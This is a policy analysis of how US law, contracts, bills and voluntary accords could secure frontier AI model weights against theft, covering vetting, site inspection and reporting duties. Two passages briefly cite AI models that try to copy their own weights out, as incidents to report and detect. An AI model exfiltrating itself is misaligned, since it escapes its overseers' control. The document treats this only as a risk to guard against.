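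Several features would suit an AI lab. The employer remains responsible for its staff, but the law gives it access to federal records and specifies the checks it must make. Plant workers don't need a clearance or US citizenship. But the rules are mainly meant to keep out people who are unreliable or might commit sabotage. A criminal check won't reveal that a foreign service has recruited someone with a clean record. A version for AI labs would need to add a search of intelligence files, which a company can't do itself.

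The clearance process for defense contractors is a second precedent. A company that needs classified information for a contract must first get a facility clearance, a decision that the company as a whole is fit to have it. DCSA makes this decision for the Defense Department and many other agencies. The company's senior managers and its security officer need personal clearances, and the company must run a program to detect disloyal insiders.

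DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control and influence. A small passive stake may raise little concern. If a foreign owner could influence the business, DCSA can require remedies that range from a board resolution excluding the owner from classified matters to a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens exercise the owner's voting rights. Investment funds linked to Gulf governments have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a review of either company would cover those stakes. An AI certificate could reasonably include a similar review, because an owner who can replace the chief executive may be able to get the model weights without stealing them.

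The clearance system is harder to extend. According to a RAND report on federal vetting, a person can get a clearance only if a government agency sponsors them and their duties require access to classified information. A company's own weights normally aren't classified, so an engineer who looks after them may not qualify, even though losing the weights could do more damage than losing many secret documents.

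The task force sees three ways around this: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legislation. Contracts already provide clearances for staff who support classified deployments, but not for everyone who works on the training cluster. Nevo wants faster clearances for key people in industry so that they can receive threat reports. That would help a security chief, but it would be hard to argue that every custodian needs to read intelligence reports.

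The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers another route to vetting. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. That help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint exercises in which specialists attack a system to test it. The deadline passed in early October. In its December statement, the NSA confirmed that it was working with the labs but didn't mention vetting. Legislation would still be useful because a memorandum can't set aside California's disclosure rules.

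### Why might an assessor need a clearance?

Intelligence agencies learn how foreign services break into companies, but they often classify this information to protect their sources. Assessors would want it because they are unlikely to test for a technique they have never heard of.

Some of the emission standards are secret too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on a TEMPEST test standard that is public only in redacted form. An assessor without a clearance could confirm that a room has shielding but might not know how faint the escaping signals must be. The shielded racks are easier to assess because their specification is public. A clearance matters mainly at SL4 and SL5, since most checks at lower levels don't depend on secrets.

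An assessor also becomes an insider, because doing the job well requires network diagrams, lists of staff with special access and time inside the building. The final report lists every weakness the team found, including those the company hasn't fixed. A foreign intelligence service might learn more from that report than from months of probing the network, and a firm that assesses several labs would hold several such reports.

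Labs can reduce this risk without weakening the inspection. Assessors can try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, so they don't need to read the weights themselves. They can work on the lab's own machines and leave the detailed findings there. The escort rule would apply to any assessor below SenL-5. This is safer for the weights, but it lets the company's staff follow the assessors. The assessors should at least choose where to go and whom to interview.

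CMMC, the Defense Department's program for checking its contractors' cybersecurity, deals with part of this problem. The department's assessors examine a private assessment firm's network before the firm can examine anyone else's. The firm's assessors also go through a federal background investigation, though it doesn't give them a security clearance.

### Four ways to inspect a site

Officials could assign the vetting and inspection to private firms, government inspectors, a mixture of both, or the company itself. The table compares these options for a site that holds a company's own unclassified weights. Its ratings of independence and capacity are judgments.

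| Model | Clearance | Independence | Capacity | Who bears liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms accredited by the government | Not normally required | Doubtful, because the lab chooses and pays the firm | Many assessors know the control catalog, but few know AI clusters | The lab, and the firm as far as its contract allows |
| Government inspectors | They already hold one | Good, unless their agency is also a customer | Strong on spies and buildings, short of AI engineers | Mostly the lab |
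| Mixed teams | Needed by anyone who sees secret material | Good if the government chooses and pays the specialists | Best match of skills | Unclear unless an agreement divides it |
| The company's security chief | None | Poor | Available at once | The lab, and perhaps the chief personally |

In each case, the lab suffers the immediate loss if someone steals the weights. Liability here refers to who else might have to pay, or who could face punishment for a careless or false certificate.

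Private firms are the quickest outside option because FedRAMP and CMMC have already trained many assessors. Their weakness is that the labs they assess would also pay them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, notes the usual conflict of interest when an auditor works for the company it audits. A firm that gives a lab a failing assessment may lose that client, and with so few frontier labs, it could lose a large part of its business. Rotating the firms or having someone else choose them would help. In one simple arrangement, labs would pay fees into a common fund and an agency would assign the assessors.

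If a lab knowingly makes false claims about its security to win federal money, the government can sue it under the False Claims Act. A false certificate therefore carries some legal risk when a federal contract depends on it. Without a federal contract, an assessor mainly risks losing its accreditation and paying whatever damages its agreement with the lab permits.

Several federal agencies could supply inspectors, but none has all the necessary skills. DCSA already inspects cleared contractors, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) reviews cloud services for the military. The officials who accredit SCIFs know about walls, alarms and stray signals, while the NSA knows how states break into networks. Government inspectors wouldn't depend on the lab for their income, but the Defense Department is also a major customer. After the department's dispute with Anthropic, a lab might reasonably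 fear that an inspection would become a bargaining tool. The lab would also have little recourse after a bad inspection, since federal law blocks most lawsuits over officials' discretionary judgments.

Government officials with clearances and private engineers could divide the work by whether it involves secrets. The officials would look at emissions, spies and the most advanced attacks, while the engineers would check the accelerators, the code-signing system and the cap on outgoing data. A government contract would give the engineers a reason to hold clearances where needed. Each side might wrongly assume the other had checked something, so one named official should sign the whole result.

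Nevo suggests a tougher form of government testing, in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's credentials to see how much damage a disloyal insider could do. Companies would have to fix critical problems quickly. Private testers can't lawfully or practically copy everything a state would do, so government testing would add a lot to an ordinary assessment. The tests would also show the CIA and the NSA exactly how to get into a private company, so labs would probably want firm limits on what the agencies could keep and use.

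The SL5 draft calls for self-accreditation by the company's security chief. This has a precedent, since intelligence agencies accredit their own SCIFs. But an agency official follows rules written outside the agency and doesn't work for a business that loses money when a site opens late. A security chief who refuses to sign may delay the company's next model.

Outsiders may also have no way of knowing when a company ignores its own staff. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some employees raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The public heard about these concerns after OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. The early complaints suggest that outsiders would have learned very little from an internal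 sign-off, though they date from when OpenAI was a much smaller company and don't show that its present security is poor.

The task force chose private self-certification but lists as an open question whether it gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-accreditation makes sense as a start because a lab could begin immediately, without waiting for Congress or for anyone's clearance. It would be more credible if the security chief reported to the board and an outsider could see the evidence. A publicly traded company, as Anthropic now is, could also face investor lawsuits over false statements about its security, but that threat is uncertain. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief over such statements in 2023, lost most of the case in court and dropped the rest in 2025.

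### Are there few enough labs for government inspection?

FedRAMP uses private assessors because hundreds of cloud services need assessment. Khan points out that this reason is weak for frontier AI, which has roughly five developers, and that government assessors might be quicker to organize and harder for industry to capture. Khan was writing about AI safety audits in general, but the argument is stronger for model weights, because a site inspector can accredit a cluster once and then check changes, while a safety evaluator has to start again with every important model.

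By a rough calculation, the inspection staff would be small for a federal program. Suppose five developers each have six sites that hold weights, and a team of eight spends six weeks a year at each site. That is 1,440 weeks of work, or about 33 full-time inspectors who each work 44 weeks a year. The NRC has traditionally gone further and stationed at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Two at each of the 30 AI sites would make 60 people. The number of sites could grow quickly, though, as labs rent more data centers.

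Finding qualified people would be harder than paying for the posts. Khan makes this point about CAISI, for which a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Most people who understand frontier systems work at the labs, which pay far more than the government. Hiring from the labs would solve part of the problem but create a revolving door, so rules would have to bar inspectors from examining a recent employer or joining a lab they had just approved.

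For SL4 and SL5, a small government-led team with private specialists looks like the best choice. It would have access to secret information, wouldn't depend on the lab for its fee, and would have few enough sites to manage. Private firms could handle the lower levels, where there may be many more companies and less need for secret information.

### The NSA playbook

Lawmakers from both parties have wanted the NSA to take a larger role, as PubKGroup's *Lawmakers Seek NSA Playbook on AI Security Under Bipartisan Bill* reported. The House proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025, would have ordered the agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. It also would have asked the NSA to describe a hypothetical government project to build AI in a highly secure setting, including how it would vet its staff.

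Congress enacted much of the playbook idea, though not under that name. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the NSA's director to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share. The guidance must also identify which parts of the supply chain and development process would most help a hostile state that gained access to them, and set out ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The section leaves out the hypothetical government project.

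Section 6601 places the duty on the NSA, not the labs. It sets no deadline, gives the agency no power to enter a company's site, and makes cooperation with outsiders voluntary. The NSA director may issue the guidance in classified form and decide who receives it. Assessors could base a checklist on a public version, but those without a clearance couldn't use a classified one.

The June memorandum comes closer to inspection. In it, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The methods, also due in early October, must include ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet requirements. Agencies may publish them only where appropriate. The methods are for the government's own systems, but a test of whether a military cluster can keep its weights safe should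 also work on a commercial one.

The NSA's work with developers is also expanding into model testing. The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, and a senior official said it wanted access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Testing what a model can do is different from checking whether someone can steal it, but both require some of the same trust between the agency and the labs.

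That trust may make it harder for the NSA to act as an inspector, who sometimes has to tell a company to stop using a site until it fixes a problem. In the statement that Lotz quotes, the NSA denied that it was slowing the technology down and said its help would let companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence". It may be better for the NSA to write the tests and attack the defenses, and for an official at another agency to decide whether the site passes.

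## What does the fiscal 2026 defense law require of companies that supply AI?

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, tells the Defense Department to write security rules for the AI it buys and to require its suppliers to follow them. The section's definition of covered AI explicitly includes model weights. The department hasn't published any rules, so as far as anyone outside the government can tell, companies have nothing to comply with yet.

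### The security framework

The secretary of defense must first develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for covered AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the statute's text in the policy database AGORA, lists the risks to address, including the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering by an adversary, counterfeit parts, and poisoned training data. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

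The list also includes insider threats, but that item refers to the department's own workforce. This is odd if the aim is to protect weights, because some of the developer's engineers can access them, while a soldier who uses a chatbot normally can't. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could add contractors' employees, but Congress didn't tell it to.

Section 1513 requires protection proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk posed by theft of the technology or tampering with it. FedRAMP and the impact levels base their requirements on the sensitivity of the government's data. Under Section 1513, a model that has never handled secret data could still need strong protection because of what a thief could do with it.

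As far as feasible, the department must draw on existing documents such as NIST's Special Publication 800 series. That series includes the SP 800-53 catalog, so the department could borrow from the SL5 draft. The department must also build the framework as an extension of its existing programs, including CMMC, which checks contractors that hold sensitive unclassified data.

CMMC would be awkward to extend to model weights. It protects the department's information, so covering a company's own weights would require adding a second kind of asset with its own boundary. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf products. Section 1513 has no such exemption, but a company that sells the Pentagon the same chatbot it sells to other customers would probably ask for one.

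### Stricter rules for the most capable systems

The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which hackers are likely to want most. Its strictest tier must protect them about as well as the government protects "national security systems". Federal law uses that term for systems that hold classified information, support intelligence work, command military forces or form part of a weapon.

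This standard covers unclassified systems at IL5, Secret systems at IL6, and Top Secret systems above that. A drafter could model the top tier on any of these and claim to have followed the statute. CMMC Level 3 almost certainly isn't enough, because the baselines for national security systems contain many more requirements.

Congress didn't define "highly capable" either. The section sets no compute threshold or test score, so the department would have to choose its own criteria, based on risk assessments and threat reports.

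Where feasible, the extra requirements should suit all of the department's software, but they may include parts written specifically for highly capable AI. A limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave would have to be one of those parts, since it makes little sense for payroll software. The preference for general rules may lead the drafters to favor familiar measures, such as better passwords and faster patching, over the unusual ones that weights need most.

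### From the framework to a contract

Second, the department must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its purchasing rulebook, "or take other similar action" to make suppliers follow the framework. Officials put standard DFARS clauses into contracts, and a company accepts those clauses when it signs.

The phrase about similar action is useful because some AI deals aren't ordinary contracts. OpenAI's 2025 award, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. DFARS mostly doesn't apply to such agreements, so changing DFARS alone would miss them.

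Signing a clause without complying can be expensive. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without fully meeting them. The firm expects False Claims Act enforcement to extend to AI security requirements.

The requirements must also be narrowly tailored, where practicable, to each company's technology and its role in developing, deploying, storing or hosting it. For instance, a cloud company that only hosts a model might have to guard its servers but wouldn't need rules for vetting researchers it doesn't employ.

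### How much delay is too much?

When writing these requirements, the secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. The secretary must consider both the benefits and the drawbacks for the country's technological leadership as well as for the department. Where feasible, officials should also be able to compare competing requirements openly and look for the most cost-effective combination.

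One measure in the SL5 draft requires two people to approve any transfer of weights, which takes some staff time but affects few people. Another bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, which could slow down every interpretability researcher who works there. The department might reasonably require all its top-tier suppliers to use two-person approval and reserve the coding ban for models whose theft would do exceptional damage.

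The weighing doesn't have to favor weak rules, because a theft also damages technological leadership by giving a rival a model it would otherwise have had to train. But delay is likely to get more attention than it deserves, because a company can document the weeks it lost to a security rule, while nobody can document the thefts the rule prevented.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the statute with Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, in which he declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo can't override the statute, but the statute lets Hegseth decide how much weight to give security. Basumallik and colleagues conclude that Congress may have to press the department to give it serious weight.

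### Who and what the section covers

The definitions that AGORA reproduces describe covered technology as an AI or machine learning system that the department has acquired, together with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress included source code, model weights, training data, the details of methods and algorithms, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. Including methods is ambitious because the definition could then cover algorithmic insights, which are hard to guard.

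A covered entity is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under a contract or other agreement with the department. Buying access to a model that runs on a company's own servers probably counts as acquiring the model, because federal purchasing rules treat services and leases as acquisitions.

The table applies these definitions to three imaginary companies.

| Company | Is it a covered entity? | What the section clearly covers | What is doubtful |
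|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that sells its model directly to the Pentagon | Yes | The copy that serves the department | Copies on its training cluster, research network and commercial cloud |
| A lab whose model another firm sells to the Pentagon | Probably not, unless it has its own agreement with the department | The copy that the seller hosts | The lab's own copies |
| A lab with no defense business | No | Nothing | Nothing |

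In the middle case, the seller has the contract, so the seller is the covered entity. Claude, for example, ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven system. The section puts no duty on a lab whose model reaches the Pentagon only in this way.

The department could close much of this gap by making sellers pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it already does with its main cybersecurity clause. Freshfields expects the AI requirements to extend deep into the supply chain. Sellers may find it harder to impose them on frontier labs than on makers of aircraft parts. A small software firm that resells a model has little power to make the developer open its training cluster to inspectors, and the developer may prefer to lose the sale.

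Any effect on a lab with no defense business would be indirect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement rules give vendors a market incentive to build in security. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the rules may become de facto standards outside national security. This seems plausible for cloud companies, which serve military and civilian customers with similar equipment. It seems less likely for a lab that sells mostly to consumers, because consumers can't see how well it guards its weights and most don't ask.

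### Does it reach the training cluster?

The law is least clear about a lab that sells directly to the Pentagon. The lab must protect the system it supplies, but the same weights may also be on its training cluster, and the statute can be read two ways on what the lab must do there.

The broad reading relies on the definition of covered technology, which includes training data and development methods. A company needs these to build a model but not to run it. Congress also told the department to adjust the requirements to particular tasks, including development. And a rule proportional to the risk of theft would make little sense if it protected one copy of the weights but ignored an identical copy elsewhere.

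The narrow reading relies on the framework's purpose, which is to reduce risks to the department from *using* AI. The list of topics likewise concerns the security of the department's own systems. A lab that trained a model with its own money, before the Pentagon showed any interest, didn't develop it under a defense agreement. It would be a covered entity because it hosts or deploys the model, and it could argue that its duties end there. The components Congress named are also all information or software, with no mention of chips or buildings, even though the framework has to cover physical security.

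The broad reading seems better for the weights of a model that the department has already bought, because the definition doesn't limit protection to one copy. Protection would probably still extend to a lab's commercial weights if the lab supplied a version fine-tuned for the military and called its commercial model a separate system. The lab would have made the military version from the commercial weights, so it would be hard to argue that they weren't a component involved in its development.

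Neither reading clearly covers the lab's next model. The section applies only after the department has acquired a system, so a new model could sit on the training cluster for months without the section's protection. An agreement that includes future versions might cover the model earlier, but the department would have to make that explicit.

A carefully written rule could settle most of this. The department can also ask for more than the statute requires, because a buyer has wide freedom to set its terms. If the department relied on Section 1513 alone and a company sued, a court would decide for itself what the words mean, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

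### What has the department done?

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, but the framework must include its own timetable, milestones and budget. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department's progress update to the congressional defense committees was due.

*Binders won't stop bullets*, a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the date had passed and argued that the framework's content now mattered more than the report. As of early December 2026, no status report, draft framework or proposed DFARS rule under Section 1513 appears to be public. The report may well exist, since the law requires the department to send it to the committees but not to publish it. A DFARS amendment would be easier to find, because the department normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. The department could also have put security terms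 into its May agreements with eight AI companies, whose full terms aren't public.

The department has issued guidance on other aspects of AI purchasing. Harper (2026) reported in October, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the department's contracting policy office had sent acquisition leaders a memo to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those directives concern model outputs, not who can copy the weights. But the memo suggests that the department can tell its buyers what to look for in AI without first finishing a long rulemaking.

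The larger obstacle may be CMMC, which the department is supposed to extend to AI while it reconsiders the program itself. The department was still reviewing contractors' comments in September, two months after it halted the phase of outside assessments, and expected to use them in its reforms (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to businesses' trouble meeting the existing standards.

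The department has just paused ordinary CMMC assessments, so it seems unlikely to add a much harder AI tier soon. Even before the pause, CMMC took years to get from statute to contracts. If the reforms leave mostly self-assessments in place, AI companies might end up assessing their own security.

The statute mentions CMMC only as one example of an existing framework, so the department could build on its impact levels instead. DISA already reviews the cloud services that host models for the military, and it could add requirements for weights to that review. That would suit the copy in the government cloud well, but someone would still have to decide what to require for the lab's other copies.

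### Section 1512

The preceding section of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the department's own conduct. It gave the secretary 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address attacks specific to AI, such as hiding malicious code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by sending it many questions.

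The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The report had to identify gaps, assess the risks of unauthorized AI software and recommend any new powers or money the department needs. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public.

Section 1512 puts no direct duty on companies, but it could help shape the rules under Section 1513. If the review found that the department didn't know how its suppliers store their weights, the department would have a good reason to ask them in the next contract.

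### A duty to report stolen weights

In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would cover more of an AI company's operations than Section 1513 clearly does. It would require the department's AI contracts, including existing ones, to contain a clause obliging suppliers of frontier models to report security incidents.

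A supplier would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempt, to spying by a foreign adversary, to poisoned training data and to a model that tried to copy its own weights out. The supplier would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior by a model. (A flaw that could let someone copy the weights seems to fit both deadlines, so the department would have to clarify this in its guidance.)

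The clause would cover incidents involving any model that the supplier develops, trains, hosts or provides, even if the Pentagon doesn't use that model. A lab that supplied a frontier model to the department would have to report the theft of a different, unreleased model from its training cluster. FedRAMP's rules might not require that report.

S. 4656 wouldn't make the theft harder, though, because its reporting section sets no security standard. The department would learn of a problem only after the company noticed it, so undetected copying of the weights would go unreported. The reporting duty would also depend on which models the secretary counts as frontier models.

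Other parts of the bill would restrict autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track people in the United States. Those restrictions would probably make the bill much harder to pass than one on reporting alone. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a separate measure, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the measure would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth at least $100 million, subject to some further conditions.

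These companies would have to describe their security practices and disclose who has access to their weights and training. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. The bill keeps the 72-hour deadline for stolen weights and the seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities. Its security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could let hundreds of employees copy its weights without breaking a rule, as long as it disclosed that access to the department. The department could take this into account when it next chose a supplier.

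### Thirty days to deploy a new model

House members have put more emphasis on speed. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, proposes an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run it, aiming to get AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

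Hegseth's January memo had already set a 30-day requirement for new models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, discusses this requirement alongside the security duties in the fiscal 2026 law. To speed up decisions, Section 1521 of that law also requires deadlines for officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

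The House proposal would save time mainly by reusing earlier work. For a new model on an approved platform, assessors wouldn't re-examine the platform's locks, alarms and login system. The new system would inherit those controls, and officials could reuse documents from earlier authorizations. The department would still test each system for security weaknesses and supply chain risks, and keep a registry of versions and their security status.

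This is a sensible way to approve another model on a platform that already runs several. But it could leave the developer's site unexamined, because checking the platform's controls provides no information about the cluster where the company trained the model. A full inspection of that cluster could easily take longer than 30 days.

The two aims are compatible if inspectors certify the developer's site in advance instead of re-inspecting it for each model. A lab with a current certificate could release a model, and the department could spend the next 30 days testing the model itself. Changes to the site would need their own review, but that review wouldn't have to delay every release.

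The House text would require the rapid process to maintain security standards by integrating with Sections 1512 and 1513. But if the department sets up that process before it writes the Section 1513 framework, officials will get used to approving models without checking the developer's security, and adding the check later will look like a new delay.

### When the contract ends

All these measures depend on a company doing business with the Pentagon, and the department's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly that can change. The dispute began in February 2026, the department left Anthropic out of its May agreements, and the dispute was still unresolved in October, as Vincent reported.

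The disagreement was about how the military could use Claude, not how well Anthropic guarded its weights, but it could also mean that no security clause would cover the weights. A company with no remaining defense agreement wouldn't normally be a covered entity under Section 1513, and it would have no contract to which S. 4656's clause could be added. Its models would be just as attractive to foreign spies as before, and the Commerce Department's brief export controls in June suggest that officials still considered Anthropic's models sensitive.

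A contract also combines security requirements with the buyer's other demands, so a lab might accept strict inspections but refuse to sign because of a clause on autonomous weapons. The department might also drop a good security requirement to quickly get a model it wants, especially if several leading labs objected to it together.

The size of the contracts also limits what they can achieve. The four frontier AI deals that the Pentagon announced in 2025 were each worth up to $200 million. A contract of that size could plausibly persuade a lab to report incidents, vet its custodians and keep better records of its copies. It wouldn't pay for an SL5 training site, since Nevo puts the cost of full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars.

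The department could make some duties outlast the contract, as companies often do with confidentiality terms. For example, a former supplier might have to keep reporting thefts for several years, or keep protecting any version of its model that it had built for the military. This would help with labs that stop supplying the department, but it would not bind labs that never signed a defense contract.

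## Should certification be voluntary, a condition of a benefit or required by law?

A contract clause binds only companies that want the government's business. To reach other developers, officials can ask for voluntary commitments, offer a benefit other than a contract, or persuade Congress to impose a legal requirement. Since January 2025, two presidents have tried voluntary commitments and benefits, mostly for purposes other than protecting model weights. The few legal requirements so far have mainly obliged companies to describe their security rather than reach a particular level.

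### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, SpaceX's AI business, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator does the same check. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

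The accord contained no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

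The reported terms treat cybersecurity as a potentially dangerous model capability and commit companies to stopping their models from breaking into other systems, but they don't mention stolen weights. Some of the same tools would also help prevent theft. For example, a log of outgoing traffic can reveal both a model copying itself and an engineer copying the model. But if a company hadn't listed weight security among its controls, an auditor could approve every control even though the company kept its weights on staff laptops. Wheeler (2026) notes more generally in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

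Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that seven companies promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards. The pledge named unreleased model weights as what the safeguards should protect, but it set no standard and required no outside audit. A year later, RAND found that frontier developers still hadn't comprehensively implemented several measures it considered urgent.

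Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, were also among the 2023 signatories but did not sign the 2026 accord. Even if the six companies that signed it added weight security, the accord wouldn't bind two of the firms whose staff run the machines that host the models.

Adding weight security to the accord would be simple, because the companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. They could adopt a federal control overlay and have their auditors check it, without any new law. Enforcement would be difficult if a company stopped complying. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deceptive-practices case against a company that advertised protections it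 lacked, but a company can avoid that risk by promising very little.

### A review framework that outsiders can't read

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI innovation and security, set up a more formal voluntary scheme. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). The White House also added a clause stating that this section of the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

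The order makes government access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but it puts no matching duty on the developer for its own copies. Federal reviewers might therefore have to guard a model more carefully during the 30 days they have it than its developer does. Reviews also carry a security risk because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

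The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework may contain security terms for developers, but customers and competitors cannot check. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that the framework leaves out open models. It also describes a letter in which five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an explanation of how developers could appeal.

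A certification scheme could still use the NSA's designation. The government now has a process for identifying models with dangerous cyber abilities, so a rule could require developers to keep those models at certified sites, with the designation as one of several triggers.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that participation is really voluntary, because the government can impose export controls at very short notice. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic gave officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the model's risks. In June, the Commerce Department still restricted foreign access to the model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The restriction may make other developers afraid to refuse a review, but cooperating didn't protect Anthropic. A company considering voluntary certification would reasonably want to know in writing what the certificate would exempt it from.

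Tillipman expects pressure to come through purchasing as well. FedRAMP began as guidance to agencies on authorizing cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. CMMC, the program for defense contractors, traces back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive information and became a contract clause. An agency can start by giving certified bidders a higher score and later consider only those bidders.

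A weight certificate could easily develop the same way, so a developer that joins a voluntary scheme should expect it to become a requirement. That might take a long time, though. Tillipman notes that industry pushback narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years.

### Export permission in exchange for security

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried offering AI companies a benefit they wanted at least as much as contracts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

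Companies based in the United States or certain close allies could send such weights abroad without a license for each transfer if they met security conditions for storing them. Large cloud companies could apply for a standing authorization to build data centers in many countries. The security conditions for that authorization drew on FedRAMP's High baseline, which FedRAMP now calls Class D, so a data center with no federal customer could have had to meet a federal security standard only because of the chips inside it.

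This extended federal accreditation to private AI infrastructure, but it left a large gap. An American company that kept its weights in the United States wasn't exporting them, so it didn't need the permission. The rule would not have covered the copy on the company's domestic training cluster, which is often the newest and most valuable one.

BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced a formal rescission, told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due on May 15, and promised a replacement. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Those objections were mostly about limits on chip sales, but the conditions for storing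 weights were in the same regulation, so BIS abandoned them too.

The department has since relied heavily on individual decisions. In November 2025 it approved chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on the condition that the buyers meet security and reporting requirements. HSF Kramer describes the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell a particular exporter that it needs a license for a particular product. Officials can fit each decision to the buyer and the risk, but other companies can't see the conditions, so they don't know which security measures would earn them the same treatment.

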